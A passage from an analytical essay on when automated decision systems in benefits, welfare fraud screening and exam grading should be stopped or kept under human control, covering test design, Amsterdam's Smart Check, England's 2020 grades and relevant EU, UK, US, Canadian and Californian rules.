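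The experiment still raises a difficulty for the argument. If sympathy is legally irrelevant, judges who are all swayed by it are not applying the legal standard, and a system that contradicts them may be applying it. The Australian payment cancellations provide a clearer case. Suppose three officials had not heard that Parliament had ended automatic cancellation, and all still followed the old law. A system that followed the new law would be right to contradict their agreed verdicts.

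Premise 1 can survive this objection because it applies only to the verdicts of competent people, which partly fix the standard, and officials who do not know the current law are not competent to apply it. But this reply could make the argument empty if an office could call its panel incompetent whenever the panel disagreed with the system. Someone other than the office and its vendor should therefore have to show that the panel was wrong, for example by citing a statute or an appeal ruling. The office could then stop counting that case as a miss, but it would also have to correct its caseworkers.

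Injustice is a harder problem, because a lawful standard can still treat people badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on Virginia, where a tool recommended which offenders could avoid prison. When judges departed from the tool's advice, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, which suggests racial bias. If every member of a panel shared such a bias, a system could match their agreed verdicts only by reproducing it.

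Even when an agreed verdict is unjust, the fact that a system misses it doesn't make the system's decision likely to be better. Offices would have reason to welcome departures that were aimed at correcting the injustice, but most of the invented system's misses are not reforms, because they penalise people whom all three caseworkers would excuse. A legislature or court can change an unjust standard openly, so that claimants can find out what the new standard is and argue about it. Claimants have no such opportunity when a system changes the standard silently, even if the change happens to help some of them.

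Under Premise 3, therefore, an office may not replace the standard in force just because its software applies a different one. The premise does not depend on the standard being good. In an extreme case, such as a law that persecutes a minority, people have no claim to be judged by the standard. Replacing the officials with a system that accurately imitates them would then make the persecution more efficient, so matching their verdicts would be a reason against using the system.

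### Judging an AI judge by its opinions

Even if a system matched every agreed verdict, we could still ask whether that would be enough for it to replace people. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that we should judge an AI judge by its output and ignore how it works. By output, he means written opinions that explain the result, because he thinks decisions without explanations would not be credible.

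Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, proposes the Modified John Henry Test, named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. An AI program and about ten average performers, such as ordinary judges, do the same ten or so tasks. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, evaluates the results without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average person it would replace. Volokh sees no reason to require perfection, since the humans are not perfect either.

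For legal questions, Volokh's criterion is persuasion. He imagines a program that writes the best opinion it can for each possible result and then picks the most persuasive. He prefers persuasion to correctness because experts disagree about what is correct, but each can say whether an opinion convinced them. If AI assistants drafted opinions that judges almost never had to revise, he would consider promoting the assistants to judges, much as law firms promote associates to partners. Using AI judges could also remove human prejudices, such as favouring a lawyer who is a friend.

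For questions of fact, Volokh would compare how often the program and the human judges find the truth. He would test both on recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know the truth. He therefore makes much the same distinction as the one between outcome-settled and verdict-settled tasks.

In clear cases, Volokh's test should usually agree with the stopping rule, because experienced judges will rarely find an opinion for the wrong side persuasive. But it has two weaknesses that a comparison with agreed verdicts avoids. First, a program can make up for mistakes in clear cases by writing brilliant opinions in difficult ones, much as success on split cases made up for misses in the Alternative Annotator Test. Second, an evaluator who reads a polished opinion first is no longer judging independently. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting manipulation, and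 that a judge who finds an argument persuasive has concluded that the result is right. The evaluators could write down their own verdicts before reading any opinions, which would show how often the opinions changed their minds.

### Reasons and responsibility

Pasquale and Malgieri say in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* that a court's legitimacy depends as much on the justification of a decision as on the decision itself. They reject the idea that good opinions would make automated decisions legitimate.

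They consider a system that scores disability claims by the words in them. A claimant might need 100 points to win. Evidence that she can walk would normally subtract 50 points, but only 25 if she needs a walker and cannot go further than 300 feet. Anyone can follow this example, but a system that learns from a huge number of past claims may add exceptions to the exceptions until nobody can explain a score in ordinary language. An agency could then ask a language model to write an explanation that resembles those in past cases, but that explanation would not describe why the claimant lost.

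A false explanation can mislead someone who wants to challenge a decision. Suppose a system rejects Ada's excuse because her letter is short, and a language model then tells her that she gave no evidence of money problems. She sends the electricity company's final demand, but the rejection stands because missing evidence was not the reason for it. A system could match all the panel's verdicts on the test files and still mislead people this way whenever it got a new case wrong.

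In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi argues that even an accurate prediction of what a good judge would decide is not a valid judicial decision. The prediction comes from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and he thinks any desirable legal system requires judges to base decisions on a different kind of reason. On this view, a more accurate model would not help, because its predictions would still come from correlations.

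Human explanations have problems too. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Cox, 2026), Courtney Cox, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that judges often struggle to explain their decisions, especially when they are unsure what they ought to do. A caseworker may rule against a claimant because she dislikes him and find a respectable reason afterwards. If such problems disqualified a decision maker, few people would be qualified to judge others.

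An office can partly test whether a stated reason is genuine, whether a person or a system gives it. If the decision says that Ada lost because she sent no evidence of debt, the office can add the evidence to the file and see whether the verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same, the explanation was false or incomplete. A system that passes many such tests gives claimants explanations they can use, even if Afrouzi is right that it does not reason as a judge does. So the requirement for reasons does not rule out automation in principle, but a system must do more than match verdicts to meet it.

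Pasquale and Malgieri raise two further problems. Courts develop the law over time, so a program that passes Volokh's test this year may not deserve to pass it in a few years, and people would have to keep checking it. Writing an opinion can also change a judge's mind, for instance when she rereads a statute and finds it does not say what she remembered. A tool that instantly writes a convincing defence of her first impression removes that opportunity. This second problem also arises when the tool only advises, because a judge who signs its opinion has skipped the work that might have corrected her decision.

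A comparison of verdicts also cannot show who is responsible for a decision. Naming an overseer achieves little if that person cannot intervene, as Wood and Rebera warned.

Pasquale and Malgieri would let software approve some claims but never reject one that is even slightly plausible. They cite a study of 1,041,383 Americans who applied for disability benefits in one year. Only 36 percent succeeded at first, but 59 percent eventually did, so more than 200,000 people waited, some for years, for benefits the government later decided they were due. The Social Security Administration already uses software to find applicants who name certain very serious diseases, and it processes their claims faster. Pasquale and Malgieri would extend this approach to other claims that closely resemble past successes. They would not require an individual explanation for an approval, because they think nobody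 can rationally contest being granted a benefit.

Other people might contest it, particularly if the budget is fixed and an undeserved payment to one person leaves less for another. But the proposal would remove the worst errors of the invented benefit office's system, because a system that could only excuse claimants could not penalise the 28 people whom all three caseworkers would excuse. It would still wrongly excuse 7. A caseworker would have to read the file of everyone the system did not excuse, including at least 271 of the 700 on which the panel agreed, without treating the lack of an excusal as a reason to impose a penalty.

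## When a failure to match should stop deployment

An office can only fail a stopping rule that it has written down precisely. If it merely promises that its software will match what people agree on, it can choose the panel, the files and the passing score after seeing the results. A usable rule for the invented benefit office would have seven parts:

1. Before the test, the office fixes who may sit on the panel and how it will pick them.
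2. The panel and the system judge recent files from the places that will use the system, and the developers have seen none of these files.
3. The office sets a ceiling on misses, and counts wrongly taking someone's money as worse than wrongly excusing someone.
4. Caseworkers from outside the panel judge the same files, and the system may do no worse than they do.
5. The system must meet these limits for each group of claimants it might treat differently, as well as overall.
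6. The office repeats the test after any change to the software, the rules or the people it covers.
7. A named person has the power to stop the system, and must use it if the system fails.

The office switches the system on only if it can show that the system meets every condition. It should give its plan to someone outside the project, such as an auditor, before anyone runs the software. This protects the vendor as well as claimants, because caseworkers who fear for their jobs could otherwise pick files they expect the system to get wrong.

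### How many cases the test needs

The office's system missed 35 of 700 agreed verdicts, or 5 percent. Another sample of files would have given a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples:

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 700) ≈ 0.05 ± 0.016

The true miss rate is therefore probably between 3.4 and 6.6 percent, or about 950 to 1,850 misses in a year with 28,000 agreed cases.

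If the ceiling were 5 percent, the office could not claim that this system meets it, because a true rate of 6 percent would also fit the results. The office has to justify using the system, so the highest rate that fits the results should be below the ceiling. With 700 agreed verdicts and a ceiling of 5 percent, the system could miss at most 25.

A ceiling of 1 percent on the miss rate requires a nearly perfect record. A system with a true miss rate of exactly 1 percent would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting 300 agreed cases right without a miss. A perfect record on 300 cases is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1 percent. Equally strong evidence would take about 470 cases if the system misses one, and about 630 if it misses two.

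Good systems can also fail small tests. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent would have a 78 percent chance of missing at least one of 300 cases. An office that wants to recognise such a system should plan a larger test that allows a few misses. It must fix the test's size beforehand, because a vendor who can keep adding files until the figures look good may eventually pass by luck.

The panel agrees on 70 percent of files, so it would have to read about 430 to produce 300 agreed verdicts. Only one file in ten gives an agreed verdict on a claimant in debt, so to produce 300 of those, the panel would have to read about 3,000 files picked at random. If the office's records show who is in debt, the office can select those files first, and the panel would again have to read only about 430, provided it agrees on 70 percent of them too.

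### Counting harm and human error

A panel of three is too small for a 1 percent ceiling. By the earlier estimate, 600 of the office's 1,000 files are clear and 400 are toss-ups. Three people will agree by chance on a quarter of the toss-ups, and a caseworker from outside the panel would contradict half of those agreements. The table shows how this changes with a larger panel.

| Panel members | Agreed verdicts | Toss-ups among them | Fresh caseworker's misses |
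|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 700 | 100 | 50 (7.1%) |
| 5 | 625 | 25 | 12 or 13 (2.0%) |
| 7 | 606 | 6 | 3 (0.5%) |

With three members, a 1 percent ceiling would disqualify competent people along with the software. The office could use seven members, or keep three and rely more on the comparison with fresh caseworkers.

That comparison depends on how the office weighs wrongful penalties against wrongful excusals. A fresh caseworker's 50 misses all come from toss-ups, so about 25 should be of each kind. The system has fewer misses, but most of them are wrongful penalties.

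| | System | Fresh caseworker (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalises someone the panel would excuse | 28 of 450 | 25 of 450 |
| Excuses someone the panel would penalise | 7 of 250 | 25 of 250 |
| Total misses | 35 | 50 |
| Total if each wrongful penalty counts as 3 | 91 | 100 |
| Total if each wrongful penalty counts as 10 | 287 | 275 |

The system and the caseworker do equally well if a wrongful penalty is six times as bad as a wrongful excusal. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. An office that shared his view would narrowly prefer the caseworker. Blackstone was writing about criminal convictions, but a benefit penalty can still cost someone a month's rent, while a wrongful excusal costs the public one payment. No statistical method can determine the right ratio. Someone who answers to the public should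 choose it before the test, because afterwards the office will know which ratios let its system pass.

The gap between 28 and 25 is also small enough to be due to chance. The office has good evidence that its system wrongly excuses fewer people than a caseworker would, but no evidence that it is as safe for people like Ada.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's experience with welfare applications is a good argument for testing a system on cases from the place where it will be used, and for testing it again after every change. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out applications that deserved investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' account of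 how journalists analysed the model. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. They find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Smart Check was meant to replace caseworkers in deciding which applications to send to investigators. It scored applications on 15 characteristics, including assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. Staff still made the final decision about the benefit, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation worthy", although the old process flagged only about 7 percent of the city's welfare recipients.

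The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. By contrast, the city found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others.

Data scientists then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others. They did the reverse among applications that didn't. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. An advisory council that included benefit recipients had already asked the city to abandon the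 experiment, pointing out that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It had also become more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot that November. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

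This supports two parts of the stopping rule. The repaired model looked fair on older applications but failed on new ones, and the reweighting that helped migrants widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. After a repair, an office should therefore repeat the whole test, including the parts that the system passed before. An office that rents a language model also needs to know when the vendor updates it, because an update can change verdicts even if the office changes nothing.

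The city measured Smart Check against its staff's conclusions about which applications deserved investigation. Those conclusions were not agreed verdicts. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation, and in the first trial the experts re-examined applications the model had already flagged, so their judgments were not independent of it. Whether an application deserved investigation also depended partly on facts, such as whether the applicant had an undeclared bank account. Some of the model's apparent errors may have been the investigators' own. The city still had good reason to stop, because the system had missed the goals the city had set.

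Accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check, which prevented a direct comparison, while Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application at the same time as the model. An office should run both checks on each application, because otherwise it cannot tell whether a disappointing result comes from the system or from an unusual set of applicants.

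### Choosing a measure for groups

Amsterdam judged fairness by the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged. The journalists also calculated other measures, and the table shows three of them for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
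| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Dutch applicants do worse on the middle measure and better on the other two, so a city could make the model look biased in either direction by choosing its measure after seeing the results. The last measure is the closest to a miss rate. It is the chance that the model will flag someone it should leave alone, which is what an innocent applicant would want to know.

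The benefit office's system has a similar problem with claimants in debt. It failed to match 20 of the 100 agreed verdicts for these claimants (interval about 12 to 28 percent), but 15 of the 600 for other claimants (about 1 to 4 percent). Unless fresh caseworkers also disagree with the panel unusually often in debt cases, the system fails this part of the rule, whatever weight the office gives to wrongful penalties. The office should choose the groups in advance and collect enough cases for each, because every extra group gives a good system another chance to fail by luck.

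### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. Students would instead receive the grade they would most likely have achieved, as the exam regulator, Ofqual, explains in its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked their students in each subject. Ofqual's model then estimated how many of each grade a school should get, mostly from its past results and its students' earlier attainment, and assigned those grades to students in rank order. Where only a few students at a school took a subject, the teachers' grades counted instead.

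A week before the first results, Ofqual (2020) assured Parliament that national results would be similar to the previous year's. It expected them to be about 2 percent higher at A level, the exams that decide university places, and about 1 percent higher at GCSE, which students take at 16. Where it had a choice, it had chosen the more lenient option. When the A-level results came out on 13 August, almost 40 percent of grades were lower than the ones teachers had submitted. Students protested, and four days later the authorities abandoned the calculated grades. Students instead received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

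Ofqual's assurance was about national totals. Swapping two students' grades leaves the totals unchanged, but one student may lose a university place. Ofqual could test the model on earlier years, when students had sat exams, but nobody could check an individual grade from 2020, because that year's exams never took place.

The teachers' grades were not agreed verdicts either, because they came from the student's own school, which had an interest in generous grades, and no other school graded the same work independently. A calculated grade below the teacher's was therefore not a failure to match an agreed verdict. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that teachers' grades were moderately higher than those of previous years but introduced no substantial bias.

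Ofqual could have tested its model against agreed verdicts by sending samples of students' work to teachers at several other schools, keeping the pieces to which all of them gave the same grade, and comparing those grades with the model's. This would have exposed the model's main weakness, which was that it never processed any of a student's work. It could give a low grade to a brilliant student at a school with poor past results, even if every teacher who read her essays would have given her an A.

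Amsterdam also stopped at an earlier stage, during a pilot. The authority in England stopped only after students had received their results and some had lost university places.

### Refusing the system or handing cases back

After a failed test, an office can keep deciding every case by hand, let the system decide only the cases it handles well, or show its output to staff as advice. Keeping every decision with staff is the safest default because the system's mistakes then affect nobody, but it leaves the old mistakes in place. Amsterdam returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was a decision too. An office that rejects a system should use what it learned about its staff from the test to improve their decisions.

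Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, make a good case for handing some cases back. They studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness. An office that automates, they argue, has to decide which cases to give the machine as well as which machine to use. Its aim is to minimise

total error = machine's errors on the automated cases + people's errors on the rest

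with a fixed amount of human time. They estimated how likely doctors and the program each were to get an image wrong, and automated the images on which the program had the biggest advantage.

Doctors made errors on about 5.5 percent of images, and the program on about 4 percent. Dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5 percent. The program's errors were concentrated in a small share of images, and doctors could use the time it saved on the others to give extra opinions on the hard ones. A simple measure of the program's uncertainty picked out 35 percent of the images on which it made no errors. Adding programs trained to predict where the doctors and the original program would go wrong raised this to 44 percent.

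In this study, the right answer was a grade that several doctors had settled by discussion, so the results do not show how the program did on independent, unanimous verdicts. The researchers also identified the error-free groups after seeing where the errors were. A benefit office would have to set its cut-off first and then test it on new files. It should apply the stopping rule to the cases the system keeps. To show a miss rate below 1 percent, the system would have to match 300 agreed verdicts among those cases without a miss.

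Handing cases back to people works only if something flags the right cases, and a model's confidence often does not. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared people with eight image models on two collections: 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 50 people, and 3,572 faces, each labelled for emotion by up to ten. On 50.4 percent of the pictures and 33.5 percent of the faces, people disagreed but all eight models gave the same answer.

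These figures overstate how divided people were, because one dissenter in 50 was enough for a picture to count as disputed. The models were also small image classifiers, and models can agree without each being highly confident. Still, the scores that measured a single model's confidence correlated only weakly to moderately with human disagreement (0.24 to 0.55). If an office had sent people every face on which the models disagreed, they would have received 1,376 of the 2,571 faces that divided them and 186 that they found easy. The models would have decided the other 1,195 disputed faces.

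A benefit system could likewise confidently decide a case that caseworkers would disagree about, and the claimant would never learn of that disagreement. To find such cases, the office could train a separate program to predict when people disagree, as Raghu and colleagues did. It should also have people review a random sample of the confident cases, as Texas does with exam answers, because otherwise no one would check them for mistakes.

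Handing decisions back to people can also burden some groups more than others. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, point out that models' predictions are often less certain for groups that are rare in their training data. If a lender withholds uncertain predictions from its staff, applicants from those groups will more often face a slower process and depend on the varying habits of individual loan officers. Sargeant and colleagues would rather show staff every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, though they do not know whether this would improve decisions.

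Part of their argument is that a loan officer cannot predict the future any better than the model can. This applies less to missed appointments, because competent human judgment determines which verdict on an excuse is correct. A caseworker is therefore qualified to settle an excuse the system is uncertain about. The delay is still a burden, so the office should keep paying claimants while they wait and publish how many cases from each group it sends to caseworkers.

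### Keeping the system as advice

Many governments treat human oversight as the main protection against bad software. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that any of these approaches works.

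People tend to defer to automated advice. For example, London police officers who checked matches from a facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces this habit without removing it, and explanations may not help, since people sometimes trust wrong advice more when it comes with an explanation. When people do override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

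Green also objects that oversight shifts blame onto the people who use the algorithm. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies that made the system blamed the officers who had used it. The chief and the companies had more control over whether the police used it at all. Green concludes that officials who do not trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections should improve it, or stop using it if they cannot improve it enough.

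Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supports the opposite view. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline workers who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. From August 2016, the county's screening tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled some high-risk reports as mandatory to investigate, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override that label. A technical fault then caused errors in some of the data used for the scores. The researchers could later calculate the correct scores and see how workers had reacted to the wrong ones.

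Workers called for an investigation of 66 percent of the reports with the mandatory label, but only 57 percent of those that had it by mistake. They were better at noticing when the tool understated the risk. When a report showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent it for investigation almost 60 percent of the time if the correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the time otherwise. After visiting the families, investigators accepted more than half of the understated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

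This is good evidence that experienced staff can catch some errors, though they still investigated more than half of the families with a mistaken label. A mistake here means only that the tool showed a different score from the one it should have calculated, and the correct score could itself be a poor guide to a child's safety. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well partly because they could consult the original records and had learned the job before the tool was introduced. Nobody knows whether people who have always worked with the tool would do as well.

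An office that wants to keep a failed system as advice should therefore test how its caseworkers use it. It could give fresh caseworkers a set of files that includes the 35 misses, show the system's verdicts to a random half of the caseworkers, and compare how often each group contradicts the panel. If those who saw the verdicts contradict it more often, the office should remove the advice. It could also try having caseworkers record their own verdict before they see the system's, which Green lists among the more promising ideas.

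Appeals are a weaker remedy. Green notes that under a right to human review after an automated decision, claimants have to ask for help when the harm has already begun. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal increased benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

### The power to stop

The people who build a system are badly placed to decide that it has failed. Members of the Smart Check team did not see the pilot's results as a reason to scrap the model, and its manager would have liked about 12 more months to refine it. Groot Wassink had authority over the project and would have had to defend it in the city council. Green would require this kind of accountability before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would have to publish a written justification, including evidence that any human oversight works, and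 the public or an elected body would have to approve it.

A stop order also needs people who can take over the work. The office will have nobody to judge excuses if it dismisses its caseworkers after the system passes and the system then fails a test in the second year. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) addresses this concern in a protocol developed at a research lab of the bank Santander. The protocol checks financial benefit, lost expertise, resilience, regulation and trust, and a job without a manual fallback scores worse on resilience. The office then decides whether to automate the job, have people supervise the software, use the software only to assist, or keep the job human. Even jobs that pass every check get a new evaluation each quarter.

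Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set the weights by consensus within the lab and applied the protocol only to simplified examples. None of the five checks measures how often the software would contradict the staff, so an office would still need to test the software against agreed verdicts. But the point about fallback applies to any stopping rule. The office should keep enough trained caseworkers to resume the work, and give them real cases so that they stay competent.

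### When nobody is available to decide

Refusing to deploy a system can leave people with no decision at all. If a benefit office has 10,000 unread files and no one to read them, comparing the system with a careful caseworker may seem irrelevant. Waiting also does harm, as it did to Americans who waited years for disability benefits.

The harm a backlog does depends on whether the office pays people while they wait. If it keeps paying claimants until somebody judges their excuses, the backlog costs the public money but leaves claimants no worse off. If people receive nothing until somebody approves their application, the delay harms them, and the office should count that harm when it compares its options.

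The office may also be able to clear the backlog without letting the system penalise anyone. Suppose staff can read only 30,000 of the year's 40,000 files. If the system decided the other 10,000, it would wrongly penalise about 280 people. The office could instead run the system on all 40,000 files and let it only excuse claimants, much as Pasquale and Malgieri propose for disability claims. On the test files, the system excused at least 429 claimants in every 1,000, so it would settle at least 17,000 cases. Staff would have time to read the remaining files, which would number fewer than 23,000. The system would, however, excuse about 280 people whom the whole panel would penalise.

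The office should test this restricted version separately. It can miss only by wrongly excusing a claimant, which it did in 7 of 250 cases, while a fresh caseworker would do so in about 25. It could pass both the ceiling and the human comparison even though the full system fails. Claimants in debt might still wait longer than others, because the system recognises fewer of their excuses, so the office would have to keep paying them until a caseworker had read their files.

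Some decisions have no harmless answer. When a hospital has one free bed and two patients, approving one means refusing the other, and waiting may be worse for both. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system can be legitimate when every alternative is worse, including having no system. The hospital could then use the system only for decisions that its staff cannot reach in time, have people check a sample of those decisions, and set a date when the system must stop unless someone justifies it again. Without that date, an agency could cut staff and then use the shortage to justify automation.

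A staff shortage rarely prevents the test. An office without enough people to read 10,000 files can usually find three to read 430, or borrow them from another office for a few weeks.

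## What the law requires and who can stop a system

An office that adopts a stopping rule voluntarily can drop it when the results disappoint, so claimants can rely on the rule only if the law requires it. For each set of laws, we need to know who has to justify replacing a person, what evidence they must produce, whether a failing system has to be switched off, and what someone like Ada can demand.

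### Six sets of rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents.

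The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. It treats software as high-risk if its purpose is, for example, to mark students' work, screen job applicants, or grant or cut public benefits, and it places duties on the companies that supply such software and the organisations that use it. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry association. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began.

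The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK version of Article 22. The new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026 and cover significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the White House budget office (OMB). It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A use can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. The memorandum presumes that AI used for penalties in government benefit programmes is high-impact.

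The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most Canadian federal institutions. Its 2023 version sorts systems into four impact levels, from brief and reversible effects (level I) to irreversible ones (level IV). The secretariat later reviewed the directive and planned to publish a new version in late spring 2025, according to its wiki page, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

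California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed health professional competent in the matter may make that decision, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances.

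| | Default | Evidence before use | If the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Impact assessment | Regulator can ban the processing |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Allowed if the supplier shows compliance | Tests against thresholds set in advance | Supplier must repair, withdraw, disable or recall it |
| United Kingdom | Allowed with safeguards, restricted for sensitive data | No accuracy test | Regulator can order a stop |
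| US federal agencies | Allowed with minimum practices | Tests, impact assessment, internal review | Agency must stop a non-compliant use |
| Canada (2023 text) | Allowed at levels I and II only | Impact assessment, bias tests, expert review from level II | No automatic stop |
| California health insurance | Software may not deny care | None, because a clinician must decide | Regulator can penalise the insurer |

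Some of the worst failures could fall outside these rules. M-25-21 does not count software as AI if people wrote all its rules, and the AI Act has a similar exclusion. Neither would have covered the software behind Australia's payment cancellations. The European and British data protection rules would cover it because they depend on whether a person took part in the decision, whatever technology was used. The Canadian directive explicitly covers rule-based systems.

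M-25-21 also excludes software that learns only by repeating an observed practice exactly. A system that imitates caseworkers should not qualify, because it has to judge cases that no caseworker has seen. An agency that wanted to avoid the memorandum might still argue that it qualifies.

### Who has to justify the decision

The SCHUFA case made the European default much stricter. A German lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

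In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so people are protected without having to invoke the right. The Court left the German court to determine whether the score had played a decisive role and whether an exception applied, according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*.

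This puts the burden on the organisation that automates, as the first of the two claims requires. It also prevents a company from avoiding the rule by having someone approve each score without considering anything else. But the exceptions have little to do with how well a system judges. A bank can show that an automated decision is necessary for a contract without showing that experienced loan officers would have reached the same decision.

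In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 by making clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EU governments agreed their position on the wider package, which would also change other privacy rules, on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They then had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 22 October 2026). The old text applies until the two sides agree and the change takes effect.

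Britain now lets organisations automate most significant decisions without first fitting them into an exception, as long as people can challenge the decisions afterwards. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, 2026).

The old approach still applies to sensitive data, such as information about health. A decision based even partly on such data may not be fully automated unless the person explicitly consents, or unless a contract or law provides the basis and there is a substantial public interest. Ada's letter to the benefit office mentions debts and children, which are not sensitive data in this sense, but the next claimant might write that she was in hospital. The office cannot know whether a letter contains sensitive data until someone there or its software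 reads it, so it would need to meet the stricter conditions for the whole system or send every letter that mentions health to a caseworker.

M-25-21 places a burden of justification on agencies by requiring them to test and assess a high-impact system before they deploy it, but it also directs them to adopt AI quickly and remove bureaucratic obstacles. It comes closest to the first claim when it lists, among the factors that create risk, the use of AI where people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible.

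Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the minimum practices to a decade of work by researchers, companies and civil society. That work shaped President Biden's memorandum and then President Trump's, so the practices have survived a change of government. But they still rest on a memorandum, which the next director of the budget office can replace as easily as Vought replaced the last one.

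In Canada, an official must publish an impact assessment before a system goes into use. A level III system also needs approval from the head of the department, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. At both levels, a person must make the final decision, so a system cannot replace human judgment, however accurate it is. California also bars software from denying care, whatever its accuracy, but lets it approve care. Pasquale and Malgieri propose a similar rule for disability benefits.

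### What counts as evidence

None of these six sets of rules requires evidence that a system matches verdicts that competent people agree on. The AI Act comes closest. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to their purpose, use data suited to where the systems will be used, and state each system's accuracy in its instructions.

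However, for most of these uses the supplier chooses the metric and assesses its own product. The vendor in the invented benefit office could choose raw agreement with caseworkers as its metric and 90 percent as its threshold. Its system, at 90.5 percent, would pass even though it contradicted 35 unanimous verdicts. The Act sets no figure and does not require suppliers to separate agreed verdicts from split ones, though a regulator might still argue that this threshold was not appropriate for cutting people's income.

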